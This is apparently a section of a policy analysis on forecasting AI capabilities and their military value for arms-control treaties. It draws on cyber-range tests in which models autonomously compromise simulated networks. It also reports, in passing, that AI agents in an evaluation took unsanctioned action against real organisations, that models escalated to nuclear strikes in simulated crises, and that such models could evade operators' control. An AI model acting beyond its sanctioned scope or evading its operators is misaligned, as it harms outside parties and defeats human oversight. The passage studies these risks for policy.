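This example shows how much these uncertainties affect a forecast date. Suppose that in February 2026 a government wanted to know when an AI system would reach a 50 per cent time horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. The wait in months is *D* × log₂(167/*h*), where *h* is the current horizon in hours and *D* is the doubling time in months. For *h*, the table uses METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and both ends of its confidence interval.

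| Doubling time | If the horizon was 5 hours | If it was 12 hours | If it was 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35 months | 27 months | 9 months |
| 4.2 months | 21 months | 16 months | 6 months |
| 89 days | 15 months | 11 months | 4 months |

The dates range from June 2026 to January 2029. The extremes are less likely than the middle, because fitting a line through many models reduces the error from any one of them. But even if the government had known the horizon was exactly 12 hours, the choice of doubling time would have moved the date by 16 months.

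The general trend was easier to predict. From 12 hours in February, the three doubling times imply horizons of about 24, 38 and 63 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a 40-hour working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. If this is right, the middle forecast of 38 hours was very close. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the report is second-hand and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Still, a February prediction that the horizon would at least double by autumn was probably right.

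The government could not have learned from that prediction which tasks the new systems could do. In OpenAI's figures for 2026, agents working alone succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them. An average horizon does not show such differences, yet a treaty may depend on just one of these abilities. Forecasts of older technologies had a similar weakness, since experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. Negotiators can reasonably plan for much more capable systems within a few years, but they should avoid terms that work only if a particular ability arrives in a particular year.

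## Does a measured AI capability reveal its military value?

A government that could predict an AI system's test scores perfectly would still have to work out how useful the system would be in a war. Most of the public evidence concerns cyberattacks, which researchers can try out on simulated networks. Less of it concerns biology, and very little comes from battlefields.

### A weapon that governments can test in peacetime

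In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview was completing it in 6 of 10 attempts.

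Earlier governments had much poorer evidence about whether a weapon worked. Fulton's demonstration for Pitt, for example, blew up a single brig. AISI can repeat the same attack, change one condition at a time and count the successes. In a harder test later in 2026, the newest model's median successful attack cost only $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

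Governments can test a rival's products too. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later Britain and the United States published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the same 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. This is a large improvement on 1969, when the CIA had no information on Soviet plans for biological weapons. But Kimi K3 was a commercial product that its developer planned to let anyone download. A state that trained a model for its armed forces would not offer it to foreign testers.

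### The missing defenders

AISI's simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

To illustrate how much the alarms could matter, suppose that a model finishes the 32 steps six times in ten when nobody is watching, and that each step carries the same risk that a defender notices and shuts the attack down.

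| Risk of discovery at each step | Chance of taking 32 steps unnoticed | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 1% | 72% | 43% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

Some steps are easier to detect than others, and a model given information about the alarms might set off fewer of them. Still, a commander who knows only the first row can't tell which row describes the enemy.

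AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy. It has no deliberately planted route for an attacker and has stronger protections, including software on its machines that automatically blocks suspicious activity. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would get through. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able to complete. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

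Zero Energy had no security team either, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned that the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Both are right, because the runs set a minimum for what the models can do to an unwatched network of this kind, but not for what they can do while people are trying to stop them.

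Tests on real systems give a more mixed picture. The security company Irregular has models attack phones, databases and live networks with their normal defences on (Help Net Security, *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*, 2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top category. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that even specialists struggle to predict which challenges will be difficult for a model.

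### From a captured network to a military effect

The models' only goal in Zero Energy was to recover an administrator's scrambled password, which would give an attacker control of the research department's Windows machines. The military value of that control depends on whose machines they are, what the attacker does next, and how soon the victim can restore them.

The military value of an AI capability also depends on what the attacker could do without it. A major power already employs people who break into networks, so an AI system mainly lets it attack more networks at once. At $168 a run, a thousand such attacks would cost about $168,000. A state without skilled hackers might gain an ability it never had. American officials saw the same difference between major powers and less capable states when they considered biological weapons in 1969.

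Countermeasures are especially hard to judge because the defender can use the same model as the attacker. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview so they could repair their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 organisations reported 142 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. The model was much less useful to the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, for whom it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

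The spike does not prove that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search. When AISI tried several models on its research platform, all found weaknesses worth fixing.

A software flaw has military value only until somebody repairs it. If both sides search the same software, a state that saves up flaws for a future war may find that its enemy has already fixed them. But organisations often repair their systems slowly, and some old equipment cannot be repaired at all. The balance could therefore favour attackers for some months after each new AI model and defenders later, much as masks reduced the effect of chlorine. Nobody has measured how long the attackers' advantage lasts.

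A lead in the technology may not last long either. In July 2026 AISI found that the best models anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. By comparison, the United States' lead in multiple-warhead missiles lasted about five years. But copying a model does not give a state the target lists, trained staff and network access its rival has built up.

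The last of the five judgments, about uses nobody has thought of, is harder to make for AI than for most weapons. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine and suggest that a pledge of "no AI" would resemble a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. A cyber test cannot measure what the same model would add to logistics, weapons design or the analysis of satellite pictures, uses that could be worth more to a large army than cyberattacks.

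### Biology tests and "cannot rule out"

In biology, knowledge tests and laboratory work have given sharply different results for AI. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI reported in December 2025 that some systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests and were putting higher-level laboratory skills within reach of lay people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with access to AI models or with only the internet on a series of laboratory tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic code.

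Four of the participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of those without (6.6 per cent). These numbers are far too small to show a difference. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but their 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

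The trial is good evidence that AI models with high scores on knowledge tests did not make beginners competent virologists in the summer of 2025. It is weak evidence about the stronger models of late 2026, and also about military value, since a state with a weapons programme would employ trained biologists. Even if AI helped those biologists greatly, that would not answer the 1969 objection that biological weapons act too slowly and unpredictably to be of much use in battle.

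Developers have often had to decide without a clear result. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability, and it confirmed that rating in September. According to SecurityWeek, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems on its own, or carry out a complete attack on a hardened target from a general instruction.

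"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for a company deciding whether to add safeguards, because leaving out necessary ones could do much more harm than adding unnecessary ones. But it is a poor basis for valuing a weapon, because a company might use the phrase either when its model did alarmingly well or when its tests were too weak to settle the question. A foreign general staff can't tell which happened, and has good reason to assume that the model did well.

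### AI in actual military use

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy to link sensors and weapons across all the services and use AI to sort the incoming information for commanders. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide investment in the project and measure its progress. If the Pentagon still needed a way to measure progress, its rivals can hardly have known what the system was worth. An army could have an excellent model but no reliable way to get its advice to the people who need it, much as the French army of 1940 had good tanks but too few radios.

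Combat in Ukraine provides some evidence. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The software keeps a drone on course when jamming cuts it off from its pilot. The gain is large if the figures are right, but they are wartime estimates rather than results from a controlled comparison. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot affect, so the software's value depends partly on how well these drones do the same job. The software is small and specialised, so its success is weak evidence about general models like Claude.

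Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude, a general-purpose model, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group got into only a few of its targets, and Claude's output sometimes included supposedly stolen login details that did not work. This is one company's account of its own product, and models have improved a great deal since, but it suggests that results against real organisations can fall well short of test results.

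A commander also needs a weapon that does what he orders. In 2026 AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulated crises in which language models playing national leaders escalated, in rare cases to nuclear strikes. Simulations with an artificial set of choices are weak evidence of how a model would behave in a real command system, but an army cannot easily dismiss the results. A model that attacks targets nobody chose may be worth less to its owner than a weaker one that follows orders.

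### The argument over wonder weapons

Some analysts think AI could produce a decisive weapon, not just a useful addition to an army. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre and Predd (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, list sudden "wonder weapons" as the first problem. One of their examples is an AI so good at finding weaknesses that its owner could launch a first cyberattack and leave the enemy unable to reply in kind. They do not forecast such a weapon, but they think governments should prepare for the possibility.

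Others doubt that AI would give one side so great an advantage. Edward Geist, also of RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI will help states hide and deceive as well as find things, so the battlefield may become harder to see. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) argue that even a state with very advanced AI would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, because it would have to neutralize almost all of its opponent's submarines and mobile missiles while the opponent took countermeasures.

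The dispute is over whether an attacker who can succeed against one target can succeed against all of them at once. Zero Energy supports the first half of the RAND example, since the models found their way into a hardened network by routes nobody had planted. The second half, breaking into every network at once, is much harder. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance against each of 50 networks would have only an 8 per cent chance of breaking into all 50 together. A flaw in widely used software could make those odds much better by opening many networks together, while one alert defender could make them worse by warning the rest.

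An attacker also cannot rehearse on the real targets without risking discovery, and capturing every command network ashore would not sink a missile submarine. The critics therefore have the better argument about nuclear deterrence. They have less reason for confidence about a war between states without nuclear weapons, or about systems much stronger than today's. No test so far could make a government 95 per cent sure that its rival will not get a decisive weapon. In the hypothetical race between two states, a leaky ban was attractive only to a government at least that sure.

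### What a test does to a treaty

Some proposed agreements rely on capability triggers, measured AI abilities that would oblige the parties to halt training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a related arrangement, with a network of government institutes that would oversee audits of the largest models and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A capability trigger would start a ban when the ability appeared, unlike the balloon ban of 1899, which expired just as bombing was becoming useful.

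This timing is a problem because a state learns from the same test result that it must stop, what it would give up by stopping, and whether it is ahead. In the invented race, a state would turn against the ban if a test raised its chance of leading from 50 to 80 per cent.

The results for Kimi K3 show how this could affect the terms. Suppose the United States and China had agreed to halt once a model completed an average of 25 of the 32 steps. In July 2026 the best American models were past that point and Kimi K3 was well short of it. If the treaty stopped only the country whose model had reached 25, China could keep training until it caught up. If it stopped both countries, China would remain behind. The two governments might accept either rule if they did not know who would reach 25 first, but once they had seen the scores, each would want the rule that favored it.

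Agreeing on the trigger early helps with this, because the parties settle the rule while they are still fairly unsure whom it will favor. The leading state can still be tempted to leave when the result comes in. It would stay only if it expected the harm from leaving to outweigh the gain from racing, perhaps because of sanctions or because its rivals would start racing too. The treaty is still better than none, since breaking a promise usually does a state more harm than declining to make one.

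Early triggers can also take effect sooner than the parties expect. In the summer of 2026, negotiators who believed AISI's forecast might have agreed to halt when a model solved Zero Energy, expecting that to happen in a later year. GPT-6 Astra, the weaker of the two models that solved it, came out that September. The parties would have signed the treaty more readily because of the mistaken forecast, but then found it harder to keep.

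Negotiators could limit what a test reveals by having inspectors report only whether a model has reached the trigger. This would hide how far behind the other states are, though it would still show that the first state to reach the trigger was ahead. Negotiators could also base the trigger on abilities that a model's owner does not want, such as evading its operators' control, because a state gives up less by renouncing a model it could not control. These abilities still overlap with militarily useful ones, since a model that can break into a guarded network has many of the skills it would need to escape from one.

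Fujimoto and Benz note that inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, and argue that AI has no comparable physical test. A cyber range does give an objective result when a model succeeds, but a model may fail because testers did not draw out its full ability. A state close to the trigger would have a motive to test its own models badly.

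One reply to this argument is that testing can't remove much ignorance about AI's value, because states already expect it to be very valuable. Senior officials in Washington already talk as if the United States is in an AI race and winning it. Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the commerce secretary that the United States must "fully capture" AI's economic and geopolitical returns to stay ahead. The secretary, Howard Lutnick, had earlier welcomed an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models by NIST, his department's standards institute, as clear proof that "American AI dominates".

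The reply is largely right about the general value of AI but weaker for particular abilities. A government can be sure that AI matters without knowing what a model that solves Zero Energy would add to its forces. A trigger would also let the government keep and use every model below the limit, so it might value what it gave up much less than it values AI as a whole.

Tests can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that on 17 July 2026 David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race because Kimi K3 had beaten American models on several public tests. Six days later, the joint British and American evaluation found the same model far behind on cyberattacks. Such a result can calm a government that fears it is losing or persuade it that it has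 a lead worth keeping, and public tests alone can't determine which conclusion it draws.
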